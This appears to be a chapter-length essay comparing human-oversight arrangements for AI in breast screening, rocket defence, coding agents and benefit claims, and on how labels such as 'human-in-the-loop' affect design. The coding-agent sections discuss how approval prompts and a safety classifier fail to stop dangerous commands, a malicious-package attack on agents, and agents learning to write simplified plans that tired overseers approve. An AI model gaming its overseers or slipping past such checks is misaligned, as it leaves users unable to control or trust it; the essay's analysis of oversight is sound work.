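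The office can't tell from her overrides how many errors she missed, because the missed errors are in the claims she left alone. To estimate $c$, it has to audit some of those claims too. In this example they contain 50 errors in 896 claims, so a random sample of 100 would turn up only five or six, and the office would need to combine several months of samples to see whether she is getting better or worse at catching errors.

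## Which arrangement suits which setting

An office that has audited its overrides knows whether its caseworkers make the model's decisions more accurate, but it still has to decide where to involve them. An arrangement that suits benefit claims may be useless for intercepting rockets. The choice depends mainly on five facts about the setting: how much time there is for each decision, whether errors can be undone, whether the person or the model is better alone and on which cases, how many decisions there are, and whether the organisation owes anyone a human decision.

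### How each fact bears on the choice

Requiring a person's approval makes sense only if she has time to judge the case before the decision is due. If she doesn't, she can still set limits beforehand on what the machine may do. Even when there is plenty of time, every case has to wait for her approval, including those the machine got right.

It is safer for a machine to wait for a person's approval when a wrong action would be permanent and a delay would do little harm, as with deleting the only copy of a database. When an error is easy to reverse, such as a change to a file with saved earlier versions, the machine can act first and a person can step in afterwards, provided someone notices the error while it is still reversible.

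An organisation has to measure the third fact separately for each kind of case. If the machine is better at one kind and the person at another, they should divide the cases. If the person is better throughout, the machine is most useful as support for her reasoning. If the machine is better throughout, requiring her approval will lower accuracy unless she overrides it very selectively.

The number of cases limits how much attention each can get. An office with too few caseworkers to read every file would do better to give them fewer cases, or to let them check a sample and intervene where they find a problem.

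Finally, an organisation may owe someone a decision by a person who has weighed their case, even if a model is more accurate. It has no such duty when choosing a delivery van's route. Where the duty exists, it favours required approval, preferably with a tool that supports the decision-maker's reasoning without proposing an outcome, since a proposal is easy to copy.

Some of these facts rule out an arrangement regardless of the others. A very short deadline rules out considered approval, and a duty to provide a human decision rules out leaving the case to the machine. Accuracy and cost can decide between the remaining options. If the deadline and the duty conflict, the organisation has to find more time, for example by making an interim payment while a caseworker reads the claim.

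### Breast screening: one reader or two

In European breast screening, two radiologists normally read each mammogram. This is a lot of work for an understaffed profession, and the great majority of the women have no cancer. Researchers in the Swedish MASAI trial therefore used AI to choose which mammograms needed a second reader. Between April 2021 and December 2022, they randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported screening or standard double reading (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025, *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer*).

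In the AI group, the Transpara system gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10, with about a tenth of mammograms at each score. One radiologist read those that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. For scores of 8 and above, the AI also marked suspicious areas, which the radiologists turned on only after reading the image without them. But they could see the risk score from the start, so even their first reading wasn't independent of the AI. They were also told to recall women in the riskiest 1% for further tests unless the finding was an obvious false alarm.

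| | AI-supported screening | Double reading without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Women recalled | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 (6.4 per 1,000) | 262 (5.0 per 1,000) |
| Interval cancers | 1.55 per 1,000 | 1.76 per 1,000 |

With AI, the radiologists did 44.2% fewer readings and found 29% more cancers per woman screened. The number of false alarms hardly differed, at 772 with AI and 765 without.

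Some tumours would never have harmed the woman, so finding more cancers isn't necessarily better. The trial's main measure was therefore interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next round, or within two years of the last round. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity*, found 0.88 times as many with AI as without (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The researchers had decided in advance to accept up to 20% more, and the interval excludes an increase that large. AI-supported screening was therefore non-inferior, but the trial didn't establish that it reduces interval cancers (p = 0.41).

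The two rates correspond to about 82 and 93 women. AI-supported screening found 76 more cancers, but only 11 fewer were diagnosed afterwards. Random assignment should have given both groups about the same number of cancers, so most of the additional ones were probably tumours that double reading would have found in a later round, or that would never have caused symptoms. Hernström and colleagues give some reason to favour the first explanation. The additional invasive cancers were mainly small ones that had not reached the lymph nodes, and the lowest grade of in situ cancer (cancer that has not spread into surrounding tissue) did not increase.

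Gommers and colleagues also report that sensitivity, the share of cancers that screening caught, was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without. Every additional detection raises sensitivity, even if the tumour is harmless, so the increase is less impressive than it looks.

MASAI combined several arrangements. A radiologist had to read every mammogram, so a person was always in the loop for the decision to clear or recall a woman. The AI's score determined how many radiologists would read each mammogram, with no person in the loop. The AI's marks supported the radiologist's own reading. Because the women in the AI group got all of this together, the trial can't show how much each part contributed.

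The trial also had no group in which the AI worked alone, so it can't show synergy. Gommers told ScienceBlog, in *AI catches more breast cancers and cuts radiologist workload by nearly half*, that the study "does not support replacing healthcare professionals with AI". That is correct, but the study isn't evidence against replacing them either. In another trial, ScreenTrustCAD, AI alone found 0.98 times as many cancers as two radiologists (95% confidence interval 0.93 to 1.04), according to *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*. That review advises against pooling the trials because they asked different questions. The trials also differed in how separate they kept the AI and the radiologists. In ScreenTrustCAD, the radiologists did not see the AI's results, according to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*.

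*Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading* (Lång, Josefsson and colleagues), the trial's safety analysis, cites earlier studies that give one reason to keep a radiologist on the lower-risk mammograms. In those studies, 87–90% of the cancers that screening found had a risk score of 10, but only 45% of interval cancers did. If the AI had cleared everything below 10 by itself, it would have cleared more than half of the women who later had an interval cancer. A single radiologist may also miss those cancers, since the original readers did.

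A screening programme elsewhere might not get the same results. Sixteen radiologists at one hospital unit did all the reading, on images from one make of machine. Fourteen of them had more than five years' experience, and nobody with two years or less could read alone.

### Missile defence: judgment before the launch

Suppose a battery detects a rocket 30 seconds before it lands. The system needs 5 seconds to track it and the interceptor needs 15 to reach it, which leaves 10 seconds for a decision. An operator might use that time to check the track. If twenty rockets arrive together, she has half a second for each. These figures are invented, but Peter W. Singer also gave half a second as the time available to the operator of the American C-RAM.

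An operator with half a second to respond can press a button but can't judge a target. If the system is right about 99 targets in 100 and she vetoes at random, she stops 99 correct launches for every wrong one. If she approves everything, she adds only delay. If the system needs her approval and she is looking the other way, it doesn't launch, and the incoming rockets get through.

Israel's Iron Dome required an operator's command to fire, but that requirement doesn't show that the operator could tell in time whether the system's recommendation was wrong.

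Neither firing nor holding fire is a safe default, because an interceptor fired at an airliner may kill people, and so may a rocket that gets through. The useful human judgment therefore has to come earlier, when a commander decides where the battery may fire, which speeds and flight paths count as a rocket's, which air corridors it must not fire into, and how many hours the permission lasts. The commander can spend an afternoon on these decisions and check them against flight plans. Baum and Laux call this advance judgment anticipatory involvement.

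Limits of this kind depend on how well the commander forecasts what will fly past. Limits set in the afternoon may not allow for a rescue helicopter that enters the area at night, so an operator who can suspend all firing is still valuable. She watches for signs that the situation no longer matches the commander's assumptions, such as a distress call, rather than judging each launch, and she may have minutes to notice them.

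The right arrangement depends more on the target than on the weapon. An approaching aircraft may have people on board, and there may be time to call the pilot by radio. The same air-defense battery could therefore fire at rockets by itself but need a person's approval to fire at anything that might carry a crew.

### Coding agents: from approving to interrupting

Users of AI coding agents have more time per decision than missile operators, but they also face too many decisions. A coding agent writes software by editing files and running commands, and if it asks permission for each action, its user may get dozens or hundreds of requests a day.

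Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports how users of its agent, Claude Code, responded. By default the agent asked before each action, but users could let it approve everything automatically. Users with fewer than 50 sessions did so in about 20% of sessions, and those with 750 did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for users who had had around 10 sessions. (A turn is one stretch of work, from when the agent starts until it stops.)

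Anthropic interprets this as a change from approving actions to monitoring them and stepping in when needed. That is plausible, but not every interruption is oversight. Users interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction in 32% of cases, and because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much in 17%. Experienced users may also take on harder tasks, as Anthropic acknowledges, and people who stay for 750 sessions may have been more trusting from the start. At the software companies that build on Anthropic's models, 67% of actions on the most complex tasks had some human involvement, compared with 87% on the simplest. Neither set of figures shows whether people stepped in when the agent was about to do harm.

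A later experiment comes closer to measuring that. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approved 97% of permission requests, but most requests were probably safe, so this doesn't prove the users were careless. A research vendor therefore hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and replaced one permission request per session with a clearly dangerous command. (Approving it did nothing.) Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused. In auto mode, a separate automated classifier reviews each action and blocks risky ones. It blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

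Testers refused the dangerous command about 17% of the time when they saw it early in a session, and about 5% of the time after they had answered 50 or more requests.

The testers refused only 6 of the 116 commands that the classifier let through, so the two checks together would have stopped 943 commands, compared with 937 for the classifier alone. On this test, asking a person to approve every action adds almost nothing to the classifier's protection, and it interrupts the user a great many times.

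Anthropic sells Claude Code and has an interest in these results. The testers worked on an unfamiliar project and had nothing to lose, so developers may guard their own files better. The comparison used only dangerous commands, so it doesn't show how often the classifier blocks safe ones, the equivalent of the wrong-override rate. Willison (2026), in a post also titled *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, agrees that constant approval doesn't keep people safe, but he points out that the classifier missed 11% of the commands and wants more independent confirmation. He worries about attacks such as a malicious software package that the agent installs because the instructions look routine. He prefers to run agents without access to data or tools that could do harm, which is another limit set beforehand.

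Auto mode became the default for new sessions on most individual and team plans in August 2026. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* reports that Claude works nine times longer between interruptions than under the old default. Users therefore get fewer prompts to check what it is doing, so each remaining prompt matters more.

People seem to think harder about some of those than others. Users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude Code presented for approval but only 3% of individual permission requests. They may have rejected plans just because they preferred another approach, but this does suggest that they read them. A sensible arrangement would have the user approve the plan and any step that is hard to undo, leave routine commands to the classifier, and let her interrupt at any time. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems. In February,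 it argued that regulators shouldn't require approval of every action, because this would create friction without necessarily making anyone safer. The August experiment supports that view for routine commands, but not for plans or irreversible steps.

### Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi: oversight that wears out the overseer

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, doubt that monitoring works any better than approval with agents as companies now design them. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

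1. To oversee an agent, a user must follow its plan, its tools and its earlier actions, and foresee what could go wrong, while also getting her own work done.
2. The agent produces this material faster than she can review it, in a form that suits the agent's processing better than her attention.
3. She therefore relies on shortcuts, such as assuming that the agent will do what its plan describes, or that code which passes its tests is correct.
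4. As she does less of the work herself, she loses the skill and the awareness of the situation that she would need to catch an error.
5. So overseeing agents makes people worse at overseeing them.

They add that if tired users approve whatever is easy to skim, an agent trained on those approvals may learn to write confident, simplified plans. Those plans would make the next user even less likely to look closely.

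When applied to agents, the fourth step has the weakest support. Mitchell and colleagues draw on research into older automation, a study of people writing essays with language models, and developers' accounts. Direct evidence is scarce, and *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), a study of software developers, notes that research on oversight has mostly concerned conventional AI. The fall from 17% to 5% in Anthropic's experiment fits the claim that attention fades within a session, but it doesn't show a lasting loss of skill, which a break wouldn't fix.

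Mitchell and colleagues propose remedies for both the developers of agents and the organisations that deploy them. Developers could:

- have the user record her own view before she sees the agent's recommendation;
- require explicit verification before a consequential step;
- group related actions so that she can review them together;
- define what the agent may do without asking, and let software check whatever needs no judgment.

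Organisations could schedule breaks and rotate staff, have people regularly do the work without AI, and stop rewarding sheer output. They could also plant known errors, called canaries, to see whether overseers catch them. The dangerous commands in Anthropic's experiment worked in much the same way. Mitchell and colleagues warn that this monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance, and that people may start to focus on what is measured. They didn't test the remedies together, and the experiments on having people judge first had mixed results.

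They answer three objections: that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines, that better tools and explanations will solve the problem, and that well-aligned AI will make oversight unnecessary. They reply to the first that a search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, while an agent takes actions the user is supposed to authorise. They partly accept the second, but point out that no interface can fix a shift that is too long. Against the third, they argue that the necessary advances haven't happened, and that training on users' preferences could reward the features that make people less careful.

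Anthropic's experiment suggests a harder objection. If a classifier stops 89% of dangerous commands and a tired person stops 5%, a company would do better to improve the classifier and ask people less often than to keep them alert at every prompt. Mitchell and colleagues could accept much of this, since their own remedies include automated checks and limits on what agents may do.

But the objection holds only where a machine can detect the error. A classifier can detect that a command would delete a database, but it is much less likely to detect that the agent has spent three hours building something the user didn't want. People also have to set the classifier's limits and investigate what it missed, and they can't do that if they no longer understand the work. The remedies are therefore most valuable for people who approve plans, authorise irreversible changes or audit failures, and least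 valuable for people who click through routine requests.

### Benefit claims: why accuracy doesn't settle the choice

The benefit office has days for each decision, so it could use any of these arrangements. Suppose its model proposes 700 awards and 300 refusals on 1,000 claims. Suppose also that it makes 100 errors, 60 of which are wrong refusals. As before, in the claims she reviews, the caseworker corrects half of the model's errors and wrongly changes 6% of its right answers. The office is considering two plans.

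| What the caseworker reads | Hours a week | Right decisions |
|---|---|---|
| The 200 claims that the software flags as doubtful | 67 | About 922 |
| All 300 proposed refusals | 100 | About 916 |

The first plan is cheaper and slightly more accurate, but the model refuses at least 100 claimants without anyone reading their claims. Under the second plan, a person considers every claim before the office refuses it, and can explain the refusal or take account of something the form left out.

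The second plan also limits the mistakes the caseworker can introduce. She sees only proposed refusals, so she can wrongly award a claim but can't add a wrong refusal. Her overrides spare 30 families a wrong refusal and lead to about 14 wrong payments. A count of correct decisions doesn't show this difference, because it treats wrong refusals and wrong payments alike.

This arrangement does not correct the model's 40 wrong payments. The office could check a sample of awards for these, and it should do so promptly, because having to repay months of benefit also harms a claimant. An award that is too low is partly a refusal, so a caseworker should read those claims as well.

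Natarajan and colleagues argue that accuracy is too narrow a measure of a system in which a person is in charge. They would also look at the goals of the process and at matters such as fairness, which they don't think anyone can fully quantify. They want designers to ask whether a task people already do needs AI at all, and whether AI would save time, improve results or both. For the benefit office, that means measuring how long claimants wait and how many win on appeal. The office could also switch off one part of the tool at a time to see which part helps, for example by removing the proposed outcome but keeping the search for missing documents.

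There is a limit to how much accuracy the office should give up. Six more wrong decisions in 1,000 is a small loss for having a person decide every refusal. If the model were right 99% of the time and caseworkers' overrides introduced 25 more errors a week than they corrected, the loss would be much harder to defend. The office could then limit caseworkers to hearing the claimant's objections before a refusal takes effect, and let them change the result only when they learn something that wasn't in the model's input.

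When a refusal depends on disputed evidence, such as evidence that the claimant and her lodger live as a couple, the model should help the caseworker reason but not propose an outcome.

### Are automated and shared tasks nested?

The office would then automate the clear awards and put a person in charge of the refusals. Natarajan and colleagues sort tasks in a similar way, and their examples include these:

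| Field | Automate | Share, with a person in charge |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | Early diagnosis of Alzheimer's disease | Choosing a treatment plan |
| Cars | Planning a route | Driving in dense city traffic |
| Manufacturing | Detecting known defects | Designing quality assurance |
| Finance | Detecting fraud | Investment advice |
| Education | Grading assignments | Updating the curriculum |

The word "automate" covers arrangements in which people still have a role, and that role varies. In fraud detection, the AI flags suspicious transactions and people confirm them. If the bank blocks nothing until someone confirms, that is a required approval in Baum and Laux's sense. If the bank blocks the payment at once and a person can release it, that person only has a power to intervene. This second arrangement can leave a customer stuck at a shop till until the payment is released.

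Natarajan and colleagues claim that the two kinds of task are usually nested. Missile defence fits this claim, since intercepting one rocket is a narrow task within the broader decision about where a battery may fire. Coding agents fit it too, because a classifier is better at checking single commands, while users seem to give more thought to plans.

Breast screening fits less well. Reading a mammogram is a fairly narrow task, and in ScreenTrustCAD the AI alone did it about as well as two radiologists. If a screening programme still wants a radiologist to read every image, it needs another reason, such as the harm a missed cancer would cause or doubts about whether the result would hold elsewhere. In some of the table's pairs, neither task is part of the other. Detecting fraud, for instance, isn't a step in giving investment advice.

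A bigger difficulty is that a narrow step can settle the broad decision. Reading a payslip is one of the best-defined tasks in office work, but if the model misreads it, the claim is refused even with a caseworker in charge. Similarly, an early diagnosis of Alzheimer's disease determines which treatments the physician considers. A designer who places a narrow step within a broader decision should therefore let the person in charge see the result of that step and reopen it.

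Natarajan and colleagues offer the table as a set of examples and didn't test it. Nesting gives a reasonable first guess about where a machine will do well, but it doesn't cover how much time there is, whether anyone can undo a mistake, or what an organisation owes the people it decides about. Even if a marking scheme is perfectly well defined, for example, a pupil who fails may still deserve an explanation from a teacher.

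| Setting | Arrangement that fits best | What would change the verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Breast screening | A radiologist reads every image; AI chooses which get a second reader | Trials in which AI clears low-risk images alone and interval cancers don't rise: divide the cases |
| Defence against rockets and shells | The system fires within limits set beforehand; an operator can suspend it | Minutes to decide, or a target that may carry people: require approval |
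| Coding agent, routine commands | A classifier checks each one; the user can interrupt | Independent tests in which the classifier misses much more: restrict what the agent can reach |
| Coding agent, plans and irreversible steps | The user must approve | So many requests that she stops reading them: ask about fewer, larger steps |
| Benefit claims, clear awards | The model decides; staff audit a sample | Many wrong payments that claimants have to repay: review doubtful awards first |
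| Benefit claims, refusals | A caseworker must decide, with help that supports her own reasoning | Overrides that do claimants more harm than good: limit her to objections and new facts |

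## Whether the label changes the design requirements

The choice of an arrangement for mammograms, rockets and benefit refusals depended on deadlines, errors and duties. It never depended on whether anyone called the arrangement human-in-the-loop, a centaur or augmented intelligence. This suggests an argument that the label makes no difference to what a designer has to build:

1. Requirements follow from what the person must be able to do, which failure she is there to prevent, and what the organisation measures.
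2. The labels, as people commonly use them, settle none of these things.
3. So the label settles no requirements.

Suppose the benefit office orders "a human-in-the-loop tool" and puts nothing else in the contract. One supplier delivers a screen that shows the payslip, the rule and the model's reasons. Another delivers a list of claimants' names with an "approve all" button. The office has no grounds for rejecting the list, because a person has to press the button.

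Some people who advise companies on AI make the same complaint. In TechTarget's *Human-in-the-loop shouldn't rubber-stamp decisions*, Dan Leiva, who founded an advisory firm, calls human-in-the-loop "just a meaningless phrase" and compares it to asking someone to sign a form that nobody reads. The analyst Fern Halper says that many organisations find the phrase reassuring but don't fully define what the person does. She asks whether the person reasons about the work or only looks at outputs and clicks "approved". Both sell advice on such problems and neither gives figures, but the phrase's many meanings in engineering and industry support their complaint.

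The same article includes a counterexample from the technology company Cognizant. Its chief AI officer, Babak Hodjat, says that human-in-the-loop there means a person must sign off on the transactions an agent initiates, and that the company builds this approval into the agent's design. For a company that defines the label this way, using it sets at least one design requirement.

The more systems a term covers, the fewer requirements it places on a design. Prakash and Mathewson discuss a 2019 definition of "hybrid intelligence" by Dellermann and colleagues, which requires that person and machine achieve better results together than either could alone and that they keep learning from each other. A designer can test for both conditions. Prakash and Mathewson object that this definition excludes most systems that combine human and machine intelligence, such as Teachable Machine, with which a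 user trains a classifier but learns nothing new. Their own definition covers almost every AI system, and they hope it will make designers think about people at every step. It may, but a term that applies to almost every system gives a designer no reason to build one differently from another.

### Three specifications for one office

The three labels determine more of the design when they are used in their strict senses. Human-in-the-loop then requires a human step before any letter goes out. Centaur requires a division of work that performs better than either the person or the machine alone, and augmented intelligence requires that the caseworker herself become more capable.

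The table gives a specification of the benefit office's tool for each of these. Entries in italics follow from the term itself. The others are reasonable choices, but the office would have to justify them on other grounds.

| | Human-in-the-loop | Centaur | Augmented intelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the caseworker sees first | The documents, then the model's proposal | *Only the kinds of claim she judges better than the model* | The documents, then rules, gaps and objections to her view, but no proposed outcome |
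| Time per claim | 20 minutes on each of 1,000 | 50 minutes on each of 400 | At least 20 minutes on each of 1,000 |
| Authority | *No letter takes effect until she signs* | *She settles her share and the model settles the rest* | *She decides every claim* |
| Practice without the tool | Not required | *Only a sample, to score her alone* | *Regular, for example 50 claims a week* |
| Measure of success | *A caseworker has acted on every letter* | *More right decisions than either partner alone* | *She decides better than before, and no worse when the tool is off* |
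| Sign of failure | *A letter goes out without her* | *One partner alone does as well as the pair* | *Her unaided accuracy falls* |
| When to withdraw the person | *Never; letters wait if she is away* | *When the model becomes better at a kind of claim* | *Never; withdraw the tool if she gets worse* |

The human-in-the-loop column specifies the least about how she works. The term would allow the office to give her ten seconds per claim. The 20 minutes in the table are based on how long it takes to read a file. The column follows Baum and Laux's strict definition, and they don't say that it sets a minimum review time.

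The practice requirement in the last column follows only if augmented intelligence is meant to support the caseworker's own abilities, and not just what she and her tool can do together.

The specifications conflict most over when to withdraw the person. Suppose an update makes the model better than the caseworker at claims that depend on doctors' letters, which had been her share. Under the centaur specification, the office should take those claims away from her. If the model was already better at everything else, she has no share left. Under the human-in-the-loop specification, she still signs all 1,000 letters, and the measure of success remains perfect even if she now makes more answers wrong than she corrects. Under the augmented intelligence specification, she still decides, and the office looks for ways to improve her reasoning with the better model.

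One office could satisfy all three labels before the update, but would have to abandon at least one of them afterwards. In their strict senses, the labels therefore impose different design requirements, although the difference may not appear until the model changes.

The law may determine whether an office can withdraw the caseworker. Article 14 of the EU AI Act would allow the model to make its share of the decisions under supervision. The UK has tighter limits on automated decisions that use health data, and these might require an office there to keep the caseworker on doctors' letters however accurate the model became. In that case, the office could still divide the work between her and the model, but it couldn't follow the centaur rule for withdrawing her.

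The centaur and augmented intelligence designs also conflict over how much practice the caseworker gets. In the centaur office, she sees tax-record claims only when the office wants to score her alone. It could collect one sample after each update and then stop, because it needs a measurement and isn't trying to maintain her skill. After a few years she may be a poor choice to oversee the model's share. The augmented intelligence specification keeps her in practice, but her unaided work produces a few extra mistakes a week that someone must correct. These mistakes are acceptable under the augmented intelligence measure because the practice keeps her capable, but the centaur measure counts them only as a loss.

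The time per claim differs because the centaur office spends the same 333 hours a week on only 400 claims. This probably makes better use of her time if the office has sorted the claims correctly. If it has misjudged which claims she is good at, nobody reads the ones where she would have caught an error.

An office can avoid some of these conflicts by using different specifications for refusals and awards. But then no single label describes the office, and staff need to know which specification applies to each claim.

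### Requirements common to all three

Most of the work is the same whichever specification the office chooses. For the caseworker to be of use in any of them, the office has to:

- state which decisions she affects, and where the process starts and ends;
- let her open the original documents, including the payslip;
- match the number of claims she handles to the time each one takes;
- let her reach a different result from the model on those claims without suffering for it;
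- record the model's answer, her answer and the direction of any change, and audit a sample of the claims she left alone;
- measure again whenever the supplier updates the model;
- decide in advance what happens when she is away or the model breaks down;
- name a manager who answers for the arrangement.

Leiva argues for two of these. He wants companies to name a person responsible for the decisions, and he points out that nobody will press the "red button" if pressing it carries a penalty.

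An office that wanted only a signature could skip most of this list and still have a human in the loop. The list comes from wanting the caseworker to influence the decisions, so the argument about where requirements come from is right for most of the work. It is wrong about authority, practice and withdrawal, which may be expensive to change once the office has hired its staff and signed its contracts.

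### How a label can steer evaluation

The claim that requirements follow from abilities, failures and measures is about what justifies the requirements. In practice, people may choose the label first, and it may then influence what they decide to measure.

Natarajan and colleagues describe how this could happen. They take the AI to be in charge in human-in-the-loop systems, and they say that researchers typically evaluate these systems by measures such as accuracy, precision and recall. For the benefit office's refusals, precision is the share of proposed refusals that are right, and recall is the share of claims deserving refusal that the model proposes to refuse. If the model proposes 300 refusals, 60 of them wrong, and proposes to pay 40 claims that it should have refused, its precision is 240 out of 300, or 80%, and its recall is 240 out of 280, or about 86%.

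Both figures would be the same whether or not the caseworker studied the refusals before signing them, so a team could finish its evaluation without watching her work.

If the team thought of the same tool as AI-in-the-loop, with the caseworker in charge, it would treat the tool as an intervention in the caseworkers' existing work. It might randomly assign some claims to caseworkers with the tool and others to caseworkers without it, then compare what happened to the claimants. Natarajan and colleagues also say that ablation studies, which remove one component at a time, are useful for human-in-the-loop systems but essential for AI-in-the-loop ones.

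How a team plans to evaluate the tool could change the software itself. For a trial with caseworkers, the team needs to be able to switch the tool off for individual claims, remove its components separately, and record what the caseworker did. If the team plans to report only precision and recall, it needs a file of old claims with known answers.

Natarajan and colleagues warn that designers who treat an AI-in-the-loop system as human-in-the-loop may make abstraction errors, leaving out part of the setting that affects the result. Here that part would be the caseworker. Designers may also test the system by the wrong criteria, with serious consequences once it is in use. A label could plausibly change the design requirements in this way, but Natarajan and colleagues give no evidence of how often it does.

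The label also influences requirements through the choice of measures, which the argument already names as a source of requirements. A team that wrote down its measures before naming the system would largely avoid the label's influence. So the premise can still explain what justifies a requirement, but it is a poor guide to how a hurried team will arrive at one.

### What buyers and managers assume

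A label may also lead a buyer to stop asking questions. A manager who reads "human-in-the-loop" in a brochure may assume that the supplier has provided for oversight, and never ask how many minutes the person in the loop has or which documents she can open. Wilson and colleagues' charge of humanwashing is about this kind of false reassurance.

Halper describes a case in which the assumption could do harm. In some call centres, an AI agent handles ordinary calls and passes the exceptions to a person. Because the agent has taken over work that junior staff used to do, the people who receive the exceptions no longer learn the process well enough to resolve them. A manager who had ordered a human in the loop could miss this problem, because a person would still be in place as the supplier had promised. Augmented intelligence in the strict sense would require the manager to check whether staff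 could still do the work unaided, and that check might reveal the problem.

Managers also have to decide when to remove a required approval. Hodjat says that Cognizant is moving towards human-on-the-loop agents as its trust in them grows. Its software can flag a transaction that is out of scope, and one agent can check another's work and call in a person. The move may be sensible, but the centaur specification requires more than trust. The company would have to show, for each kind of transaction, that the agent does at least as well without the approval as with it. A customer who learns only that the label has changed from "human-in-the-loop" to "human-on-the-loop" can't tell whether anyone has shown this.

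Many companies will soon face such choices. TechTarget cites a 2026 Deloitte report in which 74% of companies planned to deploy AI agents within two years, but only 21% of respondents said they had a mature model for governing them. A reassuring label would make that gap easier to accept, though the figures don't show that a label caused it.

Suppliers have a commercial reason to choose their words carefully. *How Terminology Affects Users' Responses to System Failures* (Candrian and Scherer, 2023) cites a finding that companies identified as working in "AI" raise 15–50% more in a funding round than other technology startups. Those companies probably differ in other ways too, so the word may not account for much of the extra money.

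This evidence consists of experts' impressions and a few suggestive figures, and none of it measures what buyers believe they are getting when they order a "human in the loop" system. Buyers can protect themselves without waiting for better evidence by putting the rows of the specification into the contract instead of the label. The supplier would then have to state what the caseworker sees first and what she can change, and the office would have to commit to a number of minutes per claim.

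### How names affect users

There is much better evidence that a name affects what people think of a system, though little of it concerns these three names. *Look! It's a Computer Program! It's an Algorithm! It's AI!* (Langer, Hunsicker and colleagues, 2021) reports two experiments that varied the name given to a system.

In one study, 397 people, most of them in the UK, each saw one of ten terms and rated what it described on scales from 1 to 5. "Computer program" scored 3.80 for familiarity and 4.10 for competence, "algorithm" scored 3.26 and 3.74, and "artificial intelligence" scored 2.98 and 4.01. "Decision support system", the closest of the ten to augmented intelligence, scored 3.45 for competence. Yet the term made no significant difference when participants judged whether the system or a human would be better at 13 tasks, from predicting the weather to diagnosing mental illness.

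In the other experiment, 622 people read about a manager or a system making a decision about a worker called Chris. The text said that the system decided without human intervention. The decision either assigned Chris to maintain a machine part or evaluated his performance from recordings of his calls with customers. Participants rated trust and fairness from 1 to 7. The table gives the averages for the manager and four of the six system terms.

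| Who or what decides | Trust: evaluating Chris | Fairness: evaluating Chris | Trust: assigning work | Fairness: assigning work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial intelligence | 2.48 | 3.00 | 4.94 | 5.62 |
| Computer program | 2.66 | 3.15 | 5.28 | 5.91 |
| Algorithm | 3.06 | 3.74 | 4.73 | 5.73 |
| Sophisticated statistical model | 3.67 | 4.05 | 4.60 | 5.56 |
| Manager | 4.61 | 5.80 | 5.38 | 5.96 |

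Calling the system a statistical model rather than "artificial intelligence" raised trust by about 1.2 points when it evaluated Chris. The task had a larger effect, with trust in "artificial intelligence" about 2.5 points higher for assigning work than for evaluating him. The statistical model was the most trusted of the six systems for evaluation and the least trusted for assigning work.

Langer and colleagues tentatively suggest that names have more effect where people are uneasy about using a system at all. If they are right, names may matter in the benefit office, where the model judges people's circumstances. They also expect the effect to weaken when people know how a system works and how accurate it is. Their participants knew almost nothing except the name, so the effect may be weaker for a caseworker who has learned much more about a tool by using it for a year.

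They asked people only for their opinions, so their results can't show whether a name changes what anyone does. Some later experiments measured responses closer to use. Across three studies, Candrian and Scherer found that users responded more favourably after an error if the system was described as "AI" rather than "algorithmic". They suggest that people expect AI to learn, and so think it less likely to repeat a mistake. If so, the users were responding to a claim about how the system works, which may or may not be true of a particular product. *The influence of terminology on use and preference in algorithmic systems* (Chacon, Montecino and colleagues, 2026) reports two preregistered studies in which people preferred the term "algorithm" to "chatbot" and were more likely to follow advice labelled "algorithm".

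If a name makes caseworkers follow a model's advice more often, whether that helps the office depends on how accurate the model is.

Other results are weaker or point the other way. In *From "AI" to Probabilistic Automation*, Inie (2024) randomly gave 954 people either humanlike or plain descriptions of fictitious products and found no overall difference in trust. The kind of product seemed to matter more than the wording. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) lists this among the few controlled experiments on how wording affects people's views of AI, and cites another that also found no overall effect.

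Findings about a single word can also conflict. According to Esade's *Not all AI is created equal*, labels that suggest a physical body, such as "robot", provoke much stronger negative responses than other labels for AI. But people in Langer and colleagues' experiment trusted a "robot" to evaluate Chris more than they trusted "artificial intelligence" (3.04 against 2.48). An office can't safely assume that a result from a different task or group of users will apply to its own.

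Even an explicit warning may change opinions more than behaviour. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026), people discussed a dilemma from their own lives with a sycophantic chatbot, which tends to flatter its users and agree with them. Labels that disclosed the sycophancy or its impact lowered trust by 0.11 to 0.18 standard deviations, but had limited effect on how far the chatbot's advice swayed people. A label stating only that the chatbot was AI had no significant effect on how people saw it. This is a reason to doubt that "human oversight required" at the top of a caseworker's screen would do much to make her check the system's output.

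One experiment tested a term close to "augmented intelligence". In *What's in a name?*, Romero-Brufau, Wyatt and colleagues (2020) surveyed staff in the Mayo Clinic's regional health system during a pilot of two tools, one for patients with diabetes and one for patients at risk of returning to hospital. They randomly assigned staff to questions about either "artificial intelligence" or "augmented human intelligence", the clinic's preferred term. Ninety-three people replied, and the two groups' answers did not differ significantly on any of the six questions. The average answers differed by 0.04 to 0.22 points on a five-point scale.

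The largest difference was that staff who read "augmented human intelligence" agreed slightly more that the technology wouldn't understand their job well enough to help. Chance could easily have produced a difference of that size.

The Mayo Clinic survey by Romero-Brufau and colleagues was too small to rule out a moderate effect. It had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.65 points. In Langer and colleagues' evaluation task, trust in "algorithm" and "artificial intelligence" differed by just under half a standard deviation. By a rough calculation, the Mayo Clinic survey had only slightly more than an even chance of detecting an effect that large. The staff had also answered an earlier survey that used "artificial intelligence", which may have influenced how they read the newer term. Still, the result doesn't support the idea that "augmented" reassures clinicians.

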